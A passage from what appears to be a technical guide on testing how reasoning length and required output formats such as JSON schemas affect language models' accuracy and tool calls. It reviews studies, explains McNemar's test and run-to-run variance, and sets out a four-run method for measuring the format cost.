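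Testers should give both conditions enough tokens to finish, which may require unequal limits. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, allowed two other large models 65,536 tokens with thinking on and about half as many with thinking off. On 171 subtasks, one model solved 97 with thinking and 96 without, and the other solved 93 both times. Testers should also log why each response ended and report how many hit the limit. If the real application has a deadline, an unfinished answer is a failure, but the report should count it separately from a wrong one.

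A parser can also make reasoning look worse than it is. In the Arabic study, strict validators rejected many of the reasoning model's outputs because the reasoning text came before the marker that opens a tool call. When Nacar and colleagues allowed for that text, nearly all the calls were correct. This mistake typically shows up as a jump in parse failures in the reasoning condition only, with correct calls inside the rejected outputs. The test parser should do what the real application does. If the application removes reasoning text before it reads the call, the parser should too, in both conditions.

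The wording of the prompt needs the same care. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* also varied only the wording, which changed Qwen3-8B's rate of tool calls by 43 points on the molecule tasks. A tester who adds a request to reason while also rewriting the instructions or tool descriptions can't separate the two effects. Worked examples can also skew the comparison, because they teach the model how to name files and refer to earlier steps. If only one condition includes them, the model may make fewer parameter errors in that condition without reasoning any better. Chen and colleagues used the same tool descriptions throughout, but some of their prompting methods included more examples than others.

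*Temperature* controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at 0 the software picks the most probable one. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that a coding model called DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 but only 20.4% at 0, while another model, Devstral-2, scored about the same at 0.2 and 0. Nobody can know in advance whether temperature will affect a given model's score, so the conditions being compared should use the same temperature. DisasterBench used 0 for three of the prompting methods and 0.5 for the two that search over candidate plans, so comparisons between these groups don't separate the effect of the method from the effect of temperature.

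Retries can produce even larger gains. Run with the same surrounding software as in its training, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on the first attempt, but 52.9% in at least one of five attempts. If a test program silently repeats the request after an empty or invalid response, the condition with more such responses gets more chances. Testers should either turn retries off or allow the same number in both conditions, and report first attempts separately. When Sun and colleagues tested retrying failed tasks at higher effort, they included a control that retried them at the original effort.

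### How many tasks are enough

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks that a model might face, and a different sample would give a different score. For a score p on n tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 60% on 233 tasks, the size of DisasterBench, the margin of error is 6.3 points. The model's score on a very large set of similar tasks could plausibly be from 54% to 66%. Small tests are much less precise. In an experiment by Sun and colleagues with 44 software tasks, a score of 59% had a 95% interval from 44% to 72%. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

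When two conditions use the same tasks, concluding that there is no difference because their intervals overlap wastes information. Some tasks are hard with or without reasoning, and others are easy either way. This variation in difficulty widens both intervals but doesn't measure the effect of reasoning.

A *paired comparison* uses only the tasks whose outcome changed. In an invented test of 200 tasks, a model solves 120 with less reasoning and 130 with more. The gain is 5 points, with a margin of error of more than 9 points, so the totals alone can't show whether more reasoning helped. The table shows two ways the same totals could have come about.

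| | Few tasks change | Many tasks change |
|---|---|---|
| Solved only with more reasoning | 12 | 30 |
| Solved only with less reasoning | 2 | 20 |
| Same outcome both times | 186 | 150 |
| Net gain | 10 tasks | 10 tasks |
| 95% interval for the gain | 1 to 9 points | −2 to 12 points |
| p-value | 0.01 | 0.2 |

The second row contains *lost successes*, tasks that a model solved in one setting but failed in another that was expected to be better.

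The p-values come from *McNemar's test*. If reasoning made no difference, a task that changed would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like a coin toss. The test calculates how often such tosses would come out at least as unevenly as the observed split. In the first column, 14 tasks changed and only 2 were losses. There are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible sequences of 14 tosses. One of them has no losses, 14 have one, and 91 have two, so

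p = 2 · (1 + 14 + 91) / 16,384 ≈ 0.013

The factor of 2 accounts for an equally uneven split in the other direction. A split of 12 to 2 would be rare if reasoning had no effect. With 30 gains and 20 losses, the same calculation gives 0.20, so chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five. Reasoning could still have an effect, since the interval includes a gain of 12 points.

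Sun and colleagues used the test to check whether models did worse on the 44 software tasks after they blocked access to the published solutions. One model solved 13 tasks only before the change and 1 only after it (p = 0.002). Another solved 7 only before and 2 only after (p = 0.18). The second model's score fell by 11 points, but with so few tasks, a drop of that size could easily be chance. The other models' results suggested that the drop was real, because all eight models scored lower after the change. If each model were equally likely to rise or fall, all eight would move in the same direction less than 1% of the time.

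Equal totals can also hide changes. The model in *CT0* that solved 93 subtasks both with and without thinking may have solved the same 93 each time, or it may have solved 20 new ones with thinking and failed 20 that it had solved without it. Testers should therefore publish the result for every task.

### Why one run per task is not enough

Models give different outputs when they repeat a task, so part of any difference between two runs is luck. To measure this, Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve combinations of model, temperature and surrounding software ten times each on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

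Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation between runs. Chen and colleagues state that it makes outputs identical, and they ran each method only once. But Bjarnason and colleagues found about as much variation at 0 as at higher temperatures, because rounding and the way servers group requests can change which token has the highest probability. In one case, two runs of the same model on the same task shared their first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and put its code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

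Chen and colleagues argue that the gaps between their methods, often more than 5 points, are too large to be explained by such variation. But if their results varied as much from run to run as those of these coding agents, two runs of the same method on 233 tasks could easily differ by 6 points. The true variation is probably smaller, since most of their methods produce a short plan in one response rather than a long series of actions. Even so, more runs are needed to confirm a 5-point gap, though a 20-point gap is large enough without them.

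Single runs are even less reliable for individual tasks. Suppose that the model has a 50% chance of solving each of 40 tasks in the invented 200-task test, in both settings, and that the outcome of the other 160 never varies. More reasoning then has no effect. But each of the 40 tasks has a one-in-four chance of succeeding with less reasoning and failing with more, so a tester who runs each setting once should expect about 10 tasks on which more reasoning seems to have done harm, and about 10 on which it seems to have helped.

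Repeated runs can distinguish the two situations. If the model solves a task in all five runs with less reasoning and in none of the five with more, chance is an unlikely explanation, because if every run had a 50% chance of success, this would happen only once in 1,024 tries. A check that needs fewer runs is to run the *same* setting twice and count how many successes turn into failures. Only losses beyond that number need an explanation. Sun and colleagues ran their agent tasks once per effort level, then examined another benchmark with four runs per task. Some successes were lost there too, but at rates comparable to chance, so they do not claim that higher effort made those tasks harder to solve.

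The number of runs needed depends on how small an effect the tester wants to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs give an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, assuming the typical variation in their data. With 500 tasks, detecting a 5-point improvement takes 2 runs of each agent, a 2-point improvement takes 9, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. With 233 similar tasks, it would take about twice as many runs.

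More runs cannot make up for too few tasks, however. If a tester runs n tasks m times in each setting, the variance of the average gain is roughly

(D + 2V / m) / n

where D is how much the true effect of reasoning differs between tasks, and V is the average randomness of a single attempt. Extra runs shrink only the second term, while extra tasks shrink both. For the same reason, a tester should not enter five runs of 200 tasks into McNemar's test as if they were 1,000 separate tasks. Carlon and colleagues handled this correctly by averaging the repeated runs of each question first and treating the question as the unit of analysis.

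Some disturbances affect many tasks at once. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists tool errors and delays among the sources of variation that benchmarks rarely measure. McNemar's test accounts for independent random variation on each task, but not for a server problem that affects a whole run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore warns that a small p-value from one run of each method cannot establish that the methods differ. Alternating between the two settings task by task makes such a problem less likely to affect only one of them.

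## Separating the cost of formatting from the cost of poor reasoning

Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether a required format makes a model reason worse. In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam, Wu and colleagues compared free-form answers with answers in formats such as JSON and XML, and found that reasoning declined significantly under the format restrictions. Complicated structure can't explain the decline, because the schemas had only two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the answer. *ToolScan* (2024), a benchmark of errors in tool calls, reports a similar decline in function calling, but it came from outputs in the wrong format, which is a different problem from bad reasoning.

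Will Kurt of dottxt, a company that develops constrained-decoding software, ran experiments on the same datasets and found that structured generation improved the answers. According to *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), Kurt traced the contradiction to the original prompts, which were not comparable between the structured and unstructured conditions. Kurt had a commercial interest in the result, but his objection is sound because wording alone can change a model's score. The type of model seems to matter too. In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo tested 11 models and found that constrained decoding often helped base models, which have learned only to continue text, but frequently reduced accuracy on generation tasks for models further trained to follow instructions.

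### Four runs of the same task

A tester can measure the effect for a particular model and schema by running every task in four ways.

| Run | What the model does in the flood example |
|---|---|
| A. Free-form | Explains the plan in prose, with no mention of a format |
| B. Requested format | Writes the plan as JSON because the prompt asks for it |
| C. Enforced format | Gets the same prompt as in B, under constrained decoding |
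| D. Reasoning first | Explains the plan in prose, then converts it to JSON in a second call |

Suppose the model plans correctly in 80% of tasks in run A, 72% in B, 70% in C and 78% in D (the numbers are invented). The differences then mean the following.

- 100 − A = 20 points: the model fails even without a format, so better formatting cannot rescue these tasks.
- A − B = 8 points: the cost of asking for the format.
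- B − C = 2 points: the further cost of enforcing it.
- D − C = 8 points: what the model recovers by reasoning before it formats.
- A − D = 2 points: what the conversion loses.

The format tax is A − C, or 10 points. With these results, a developer would gain 8 points from a second call and almost nothing from a better constrained decoder. If A were 50% and the other runs were close to it, the developer should work on the model's reasoning or choose another model.

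A thinking mode can replace the second call in run D, because it also puts the reasoning before the format. But thinking may also improve free-form answers, so the baseline should then be a free-form run with thinking. All the runs should have the same task description, the same invitation to reason and enough tokens to finish.

The scores in run A depend on how the tester finds the answer in the prose. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026), a book about evaluating and serving open models, the same Qwen3-8B answers to school mathematics problems scored from 55% to 90% under three extraction rules. Extraction can also inflate the tax. When Lee and colleagues used a program to extract answers to their mathematics problems, the average tax was 10.1 points. The program often missed correct answers inside format markup, and the tax fell to 6.6 points after they replaced the program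 with a language model as judge.

Runs B and C should each get two scores. A *strict* score counts a plan only if it is right and in the required format, while a *lenient* score counts any output in which a reader could find the right plan. The choice of score can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that in run B, 60 of 100 outputs are valid JSON, and 50 of those contain the right plan. The other 40 have some defect, such as stray text around the JSON, but 30 of them still contain the right plan. The strict score is 50 and the lenient score is 80. If the model always picks the most probable token, enforcement leaves the 60 valid outputs unchanged and forces the other 40 into valid JSON. Suppose 20 of those 40 come out right. Both scores are now 70, so enforcement has raised the strict score by 20 points and lowered the lenient score by 10.

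### Does the cost come from the request or from the decoder?

Lee and colleagues carried out all four runs, with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX as the formats. Their ten models included six open ones with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning benchmarks were 500 competition mathematics problems, 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 logic puzzles. They used McNemar's test to compare structured answers with free-form ones for each open model, benchmark and format, with and without enforcement. Of the 144 comparisons, 72 showed a significant loss and 4 a significant gain. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results, split between losses and gains, so it could explain the gains but not the large number of losses.

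The losses were most common in mathematics (40 of 48 comparisons) and least common in science (6 of 48), perhaps partly because the science test has fewer questions.

Most of the accuracy loss came from requesting a format rather than enforcing it. Averaged over the open models, accuracy was 61.5% in free form, 57.3% with a requested format and 55.7% with an enforced one. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not improve accuracy. The pattern held in a narrower comparison that kept the prompt identical. Of the 39 combinations of model, test and format with a significant effect, 36 already showed it with the request alone, and 3 showed it only under enforcement.

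Lee and colleagues suggest that requesting a format shortens the visible reasoning. Structured outputs were shorter than free-form ones in 71% of pairs, and the median difference across all pairs was 162 tokens. About a quarter of the answers that were correct in free form became wrong in a structured format, and this share exceeded 40% where the length had changed most. Some of those reversals are noise, because the researchers took a single sample per question at temperature 1.0. Those losses alone would have lowered accuracy by about 15 points, but it fell by only 4 to 6, so many wrong answers must have become right.

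The average over four formats also hides the results for JSON, the format developers mostly use. On the mathematics problems, requesting JSON lowered the six open models' scores by 6.6 points on average, and enforcing it increased the loss to 11.0 points. The decoder's share of the loss was therefore much larger there than in the study as a whole. Verma goes further and attributes the loss from formatting to enforcement in the chapter "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request". A tester can't assume that either the request or the decoder is the main cause in a new model, so the procedure includes both run B and run C.

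Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, defend enforcement with a proof and with experiments on open models of up to 32 billion parameters. If Z₁, Z₂ and so on are the total probabilities that the model gave to the legal tokens at each step, then after rescaling the probability of a particular valid output y is

p_constrained(y) = p(y) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

Each Z is at most 1, so enforcing the schema never makes a valid output less likely. As long as the schema allows the right answer, enforcement cannot lower the expected strict score.

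The proof is compatible with the losses that Lee and colleagues measured, because they scored leniently. Lenient scoring can accept right answers in the wrong format, which strict scoring counts as failures. The proof does not cover these answers, and enforcement can make them wrong. Strictness made a large difference in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues. Gemma2-9B scored 0% on school mathematics problems when they asked for JSON without enforcing it, and 86.7% when they enforced the schema. Almost none of the unenforced outputs parsed. The researchers rejected even correct JSON inside a Markdown code fence, the marks that set off a block of code, although many applications strip these marks.

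Their more useful finding is that a schema can improve answers by ruling out impossible ones. One of their tasks was to join the last letters of four names. When the model reasoned in prose and then wrote its answer in JSON, Llama3-8B scored 53.6% whether or not the format was enforced. Requiring exactly four letters raised the score to 71.0%. In one example, a model correctly listed the letters a, a, d and y but then wrote "aaday", which the constraint corrected to "aady". A schema for tool calls can similarly specify the permitted range of a step number, but it needs to agree with the prompt. In a small test on film reviews, the prompt asked for "Positive" or "Negative" but the constraint allowed only substitutes such as "Favorable" or "Disappointing", and Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.4%.

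Enforcing the output format leaves more errors uncorrected in some models than in others. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) describes a gap between valid and correct outputs that depends on model size.

### Reasoning first and formatting second

In the open models Lee and colleagues tested, answering in one call and formatting the answer in a second recovered most of the accuracy lost to formatting. The second call improved accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons with single-call formatting and reduced it in 2. Thinking improved it in 43 and reduced it in 11. The second call is therefore less likely to reduce accuracy, but it roughly doubles the number of tokens.

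Qwen3-32B shows both effects clearly. On mathematics without thinking, it lost about 7 points when it reasoned and formatted in one call, but did slightly better than in free form with a second call. Thinking raised its free-form accuracy from 84% to 94%, and its structured answers stayed close to that higher level. The results with thinking are harder to interpret for some other models. Olmo 3 7B's free-form accuracy on the science questions fell from 43% to 32% with thinking, perhaps because it reached the 8,192-token limit. A small format tax relative to that lower baseline does not indicate much recovery.

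Thinking didn't help with writing tasks. When Lee and colleagues asked for LaTeX, a markup language for documents, Qwen3-32B's quality score dropped by 6.8 points without thinking and 8.4 with it. With a second call and no thinking, the score dropped by 0.5 points. The judge, another language model, gave similar scores after the researchers stripped the markup, so the look of the text alone does not explain the loss.

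A format can also improve reasoning. When Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano answered logic puzzles in free form, it often started filling in a table before it had worked through the clues. Answering in JSON made it reason in order in a separate field, and its accuracy rose.

### Large schemas and short token limits

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports the largest losses. Fan argues that formatting competes with reasoning for a model's limited capacity, so a model can do both only if it has capacity to spare. Fan tested four closed models on 100 hard mathematics problems, using a JSON prompt of 1,774 characters and an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt of 82. The JSON prompt required a restatement of the problem, a list of known values, a strategy, likely pitfalls, a check on every step and an alternative method.

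Such a schema gives the model extra work as well as a format to follow. Fan therefore added a control prompt that asked for the same content in prose. It was 1,280 characters long, roughly matching the JSON prompt.

| Model | Chain of thought | Detailed prose | Large JSON schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

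Judging by the table, the extra instructions lowered Haiku's score by 8 points and the format lowered it by another 28. But Lee and colleagues found no loss from formatting in the same model, Haiku 4.5.

The main reason for the conflict is the token limit. Fan allowed 2,048 tokens, and with the large schema, Haiku hit that limit on 49% of problems. Fan then repeated the test with higher limits.

| Haiku 4.5 | Token limit | Responses cut off | Accuracy |
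|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 2,048 | 0% | 88.7% |
| Large JSON schema | 2,048 | 49% | 52.5% |
| Large JSON schema | 4,096 | 9% | 81.7% |
| Large JSON schema | 8,192 | 2% | 84.0% |

With 8,192 tokens, the limit that Lee and colleagues used, the loss shrinks from 36 points to fewer than 5. That is better than the detailed-prose result at the lower limit, so the 28 points in the first table mostly reflect responses running out of tokens. Fan reports no parse failures, but the JSON was not necessarily complete. When the scoring program could not parse the JSON, it took the last number in the text, which was usually wrong in an unfinished response.

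The two studies also used very different schemas. Lee and colleagues used a schema with two fields. When Fan varied schema size in a separate experiment, Haiku lost nothing with a similar two-field schema, even with only 2,048 tokens.

| Model | Chain of thought | Reasoning and answer | Approach, steps and answer | Large schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
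| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

GPT-4o-mini's results are the best evidence for the capacity account. The model never hit the token limit, and raising the limit barely changed its score with the large schema, from 34% to 36%. But Fan's schemas differ in length, number of fields and nesting all at once, so the table cannot show which of these lowered the score.

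Spare capacity is also hard to measure independently of the loss it is supposed to predict. Haiku and Sonnet were about equally accurate with chain of thought, yet only Haiku's accuracy collapsed. Fan points out that Haiku needed a median of 665 tokens for problems that Sonnet solved in 94, and treats the difference as a sign of Sonnet's greater capacity. But a token limit is a simpler explanation and is enough to account for Haiku's collapse, because a model that writes seven times as much will reach the limit sooner.

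Sonnet's result with the large schema is uncertain. It scored 93% in the schema experiment, but 60% and 63% when Fan later repeated that condition. Its scores in the other conditions stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how the provider served the model, which nobody outside the company can check, and keeps the original figure. If the later runs are more typical, the large schema lowered a strong model's score by about 30 points, and the contrast between strong and weak models largely disappears. A change that made Sonnet's responses longer could have caused a drop in this condition alone, since the large schema leaves the least room under the token limit.

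Fan also tested delayed formatting within a single call, telling the model to solve the problem in prose and then rewrite the solution as JSON. Haiku rose from 54% to 82%, and GPT-4o-mini from 37% to 57%. However, the delayed version also used a much smaller schema. Haiku did at least as well with a schema of similar size and no delay, so the smaller schema may explain its whole recovery. GPT-4o-mini did not, which suggests that the delay itself helped that model.

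Fan also tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 133 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Opus solved 96.2% with chain of thought and 91.0% with JSON. It solved 10 problems only without JSON and 3 only with it, a difference that could be chance (McNemar's test, p = 0.09). With extended thinking, Anthropic's name for a separate reasoning phase, the JSON score rose to 94.7% and the gap narrowed from 5.3 points to 2.3. On graduate-level science questions, Opus scored 4 points lower with JSON, which again could be chance. Combining the mathematics and science results gives p = 0.024, but Fan decided to combine them after seeing the results, and adding a third, much harder test raises p to 0.17. JSON may slightly reduce Opus's accuracy on hard problems, but there is too little data to establish this.

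### A null result on GPT-4o

To answer Kurt's objection, Yuan and colleagues gave every format equivalent instructions. They tested GPT-4o on eight datasets, including arithmetic, credit decisions and code, using plain text, JSON, XML and YAML. They wrote several versions of the instructions and, for each one, used McNemar's test to compare each structured format with plain text. Then they combined the results and sorted each case by whether the format, the instructions, both or neither had an effect. They found no causal effect of the format in 43 of 48 cases.

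The 48 cases are 24 combinations of dataset and format, each judged at two significance thresholds. At the 5% threshold, 2 of the 24 showed an effect, and chance alone would produce about one. YAML raised accuracy on a letter puzzle from 94.0% to 97.7%, and JSON lowered GPT-4o's accuracy at tracking shuffled objects from 99.2% to 96.5%.

Some of the null results may hide a real effect. On questions about computer operations, accuracy was 25% in plain text and 33% in JSON, but the difference was not statistically significant. Several of the other datasets were so easy for GPT-4o that format could make little difference. Even so, the study is good evidence against a large, general loss of accuracy from formatting for this model. It also fits Fan's results. Yuan and colleagues used only a reasoning field and an answer field, and GPT-4o did not lose accuracy with that kind of schema on Fan's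 harder problems either.

The small models in the study were more sensitive, with effects in 7 of 24 cases. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, was consistently unaffected. GPT-4o's answers were better on five of the eight datasets when the researchers obtained JSON through function calling instead of a written request.

### Formats that leave no room to reason

A two-field schema gives the model a field for working out the answer. If the schema has no such field and the model has no thinking phase, the format can prevent reasoning. With a schema that asked only for the answer, GPT-4o's accuracy on Fan's mathematics problems fell from 56% to 17%. Adding a reasoning field raised it to 59%.

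Lee and colleagues summarize a theorem from CRANE, a 2025 paper by Banerjee and colleagues, that gives a theoretical reason for this. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, but it can solve longer problems by writing intermediate results and reading them back. If the grammar allows only a finite set of outputs and no reasoning, the model can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve. Mathematicians generally believe that many step-by-step computations lie outside this class. The theorem does not apply to a schema with an open-ended reasoning field, or to a model that thinks before the constraint begins. To avoid the limit, CRANE adds rules to the grammar that allow reasoning before the structured answer.

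Forced function calling, in which the application requires the model to call a tool, can create the same problem. The models that Fan tested in this mode wrote only the tool's arguments, with no reasoning beforehand. GPT-4o-mini solved 10% of the mathematics problems this way, compared with 60% using chain of thought. It solved 51% in JSON mode, which doesn't force a call, but with only 100 problems, the difference between 51% and 60% could be due to chance.

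JSON syntax cannot be the main cause of the 10%. GPT-4o-mini scored 59% when Fan let it reason in one turn and submit its answer through a tool in the next. Haiku, which could write text before its tool call, scored 88%. When the tool was optional, GPT-4o-mini used it on only 8 of the 100 problems and scored 57%. Developers who need to force a call can give the model a turn to reason first, add a reasoning field to the arguments, or use a model that thinks before it acts. They should also confirm that the interface allows thinking with a forced call.

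### From mathematics problems to tool calls

Johnson, Pain and West (2025), in *Natural Language Tools*, tested the format tax on tool selection. Instead of writing a JSON call, the models listed every available tool, each followed by YES or NO, and a simple program read the list. Across ten models, this raised the share of requests for which the model chose exactly the right tools from 69.1% to 87.5%. GPT-5 improved from 86% to 92%, and Kimi K2 from 40% to 90%. The open models gained 26 points on average and the closed ones 11.

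However, the comparison changes more than the format. The natural-language prompt included an instruction to think before answering, which the standard tool interface lacked. The YES/NO list also made the model consider every tool and separated the choice of tools from the reply to the user. The list is also a required format, though an easier one. A better control would have been a JSON object with a reasoning field and a true-or-false field for each tool. If it had scored as well as the list, the gain would have come from the thinking and the checklist.

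The test was also narrow, with only 32 different requests, half for a music venue's customer service and half for a mental-health service. None of the tools took any arguments, so Johnson and colleagues could measure whether a model picked the right tools but not whether it filled in the right values.

The mathematics results may also not carry over to tool workflows. A mathematics answer is usually one number, which a second call can copy with little risk. A flood plan contains file names, dates and references to earlier steps. If the prose leaves a reference ambiguous, the second call can turn a sound plan into a wrong one or repair a vague plan by luck. Two-pass formatting could therefore recover less in tool workflows than in mathematics, or appear to recover more than it does. Lee and colleagues warn against extending their results to function calling, where a constraint can encode what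 is correct as well as how to present it. Nguyen and colleagues leave complex output formats to future work.

Nor do these studies explain instruction clash, the reverse effect, which Chen and colleagues saw in DeepSeek-V3.2.

Lee and colleagues ran the most relevant tests of strict schemas on fairly recent models, using the providers' own interfaces. With enforced JSON and no thinking, GPT-5.4 nano, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored between 2 points lower and 8 points higher on the three reasoning tests than they did in free form. But enforcing an XML grammar lowered GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score by 59 points, because the model often filled the answer field with a placeholder, such as a promise to solve the problem. The older GPT-5 nano handled the same grammar well. Lee and colleagues suspect that the newer model's training on structured output had concentrated on JSON.

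None of these studies tests the current flagship models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2, on a strict schema for a tool workflow. Both models always reason before they answer, so the earlier results give some grounds to expect that formatting will reduce their accuracy only slightly, at least for JSON with a modest schema. A tester who needs to know the size of the effect will have to do the four runs on the real tools.

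For the flood task, an expert should mark the prose in run A against the same requirements as the JSON plans. For run D, the tester should also give the converter a set of complete and correct prose plans and count how many come out wrong as JSON, since those errors come from the conversion. The set should also include some plans with a missing or ambiguous reference, to find out how often the converter fills the gap without reporting it.

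## How much to reason before a single tool call, and when reasoning picks the wrong tool

A single tool call is the smallest executable output worth testing. The model decides whether to call a tool, picks one, and fills in its arguments. More reasoning can improve one of these decisions and damage another, so a tester needs to count errors separately for each.

### Short and long reasoning in small models

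In *Brief Is Better*, Qi (2026) measured how the length of the reasoning affects the tool call that follows. The test used 200 requests from BFCL, each with two to four functions (BFCL's word for tools). The model had to name the right function and supply its arguments in JSON. The main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from 2024.

The researchers prompted the model to make the call immediately when the budget was 0 tokens, and to think step by step when it was larger. The software cut the reasoning off at the limit, added a line introducing the JSON call, and let the model write the call.

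| Reasoning tokens | Correct | Invented function | Wrong function from the list | Wrong arguments | No readable JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0% | 3.0% | 30.5% | 19.5% | 3.0% |
| 32 | 64.0% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| 64 | 58.0% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 38.5% | 0.0% |
| 128 | 51.5% | 8.5% | 10.5% | 29.0% | 0.5% |
| 256 | 25.0% | 18.0% | 28.0% | 27.5% | 1.5% |
| 512 | 22.5% | 20.0% | 32.5% | 23.5% | 1.5% |

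With 32 tokens of reasoning, roughly two sentences, the model almost stopped choosing the wrong function from the list. Accuracy rose by less than the wrong-function rate fell, because more calls named the right function but had wrong arguments. The average also hides that the short reasoning corrected 60 requests but spoiled 20 that the model had got right without it. A budget of 16 tokens gave even higher accuracy, at 71.5%.

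With 256 tokens of reasoning, accuracy fell well below the result with no reasoning because the model named the wrong functions. For one request, every function on the list concerned the weather, but the model called `photosynthesis.process`, which did not exist. Broken formatting was not the cause, since unreadable JSON stayed rare. Repeating the format instruction just before the call didn't help either, as accuracy on 100 of the requests was 15% with the reminder and 22% without it.

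### Naming the function first

Short reasoning seemed to work by choosing a function, so Qi wrote a template, called function routing, that makes this step explicit. The prompt ends with "Function:", so the model has to begin its reasoning with a function name. It then lists the key arguments, keeping the reasoning to 30 tokens or fewer, and writes the JSON call.

An alternative is to constrain the function name. In Qi's version of constrained decoding, the model reasons freely, and the software then computes the probability the model assigns to each function name on the list. The software inserts the most probable name into the JSON, and the model writes the arguments without constraint. The table compares the methods on the 1.5B model and a larger one from the same family.

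| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 44.0% | 40.5% |
| No reasoning, constrained name | 47.5% | 58.5% |
| 32 tokens | 64.0% | 82.5% |
| 32 tokens, constrained name | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| 256 tokens | 25.0% | 18.0% |
| 256 tokens, constrained name | 58.0% | 33.5% |
| Function-routing template | 64.0% | 83.0% |

The template was as accurate as 32 tokens of free reasoning, and none of its final calls was to an invented function. It was less accurate than 16 tokens of free reasoning, especially on the smaller model, but a developer can use it without first searching for the best token budget.

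On the 7B model, the template beat the constrained name by 19.5 points. Qi concludes that structured reasoning does something that constraining the output cannot. But with 32 tokens of reasoning, the constrained runs on this model always picked the right function, and every failure was in the arguments. Some outputs were malformed, and others continued into a made-up new prompt. Qi suggests that the model's output was disrupted because the software had inserted the name. But a language model predicts the next token from the text so far, whoever wrote it, so the insertion can matter only if it changes the text's tokenization or layout. The gap is therefore better evidence about this implementation than about constrained decoding. Enforcing the whole schema would also have prevented the malformed arguments.

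The constrained results also cast doubt on Qi's explanation that performance collapses at 256 tokens because long reasoning misdirects the model to the wrong function. If that explanation were right, the model should have ranked the wrong function highest even when it had to choose from the list. But with the constraint, the 1.5B model named a wrong function in 24.5% of requests without reasoning, in 1.5% after 32 tokens, and in none after 256. So the model apparently still ranked the functions well after long reasoning.

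More likely, the model had finished reasoning and kept writing. Neither Qwen model ever stopped on its own, even at 512 tokens, which is far more than such a request needs. By the time the software prompted it for the call, the model may have moved on to another exercise it had made up, which would explain the photosynthesis function. Results from Microsoft's Phi-3-mini support this explanation. At 256 tokens, it ended its own reasoning in 68% of cases, and its accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 66.5%, compared with 29.5% without reasoning.

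Routing also explains less of the benefit on the larger model. Without reasoning, the 7B model chose a wrong function from the list in only 16% of requests, but 32 tokens of reasoning raised its accuracy by 42 points, so most of that gain must have come from better arguments or more readable output.

These are small, older models without training in long reasoning. A prompt told them to reason, and the software cut their reasoning off. Qi recommends 8 to 32 tokens for function calls but acknowledges that models trained to reason may need far more. That range is unsuitable for a thinking mode, where it would cut off nearly every response.

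### Longer templates

Dang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a seven-step template in *Improving Large Language Models Function Calling and Interpretability via Guided-Structured Templates*. The model identifies the functions, decides whether any is relevant, reads the documentation, extracts the values, converts them where necessary, drafts the call and checks it. The table gives average scores on an earlier version of BFCL.

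| Model | No reasoning | "Think step by step" | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.5 | 78.7 | 80.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.8 | 66.7 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77.3 | 62.3 | 73.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 57.6 | 48.9 | 46.9 |

Free reasoning lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score by 15 points. Dang and colleagues suggest this may be because the model's training had concentrated on direct calls. With the template, it regained most of those points, and on a second benchmark, Nexus, it did best with the template. Mistral-7B had trouble following the template. After training on about 10,800 examples of template reasoning, it scored 71.4 on BFCL, compared with 66.5 after training on calls alone.

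Some of the template's benefit doesn't depend on written reasoning. When GPT-4o returned only the call, through its function-calling interface, adding the template to the prompt still raised its score from 74.8 to 80.3. The template evidently helps partly by giving the model better instructions. A tester who wants to attribute a gain to reasoning should therefore include a condition in which the prompt includes the template but the model writes only the call.

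A more detailed template can also make the model worse at deciding whether to call a function at all. Dang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on reasoning from a simple template and from the detailed one. The detailed version raised the model's score on realistic user requests from 55.6 to 63.7, but lowered its score for judging whether any function was relevant from 80.3 to 75.6.

### When no tool fits

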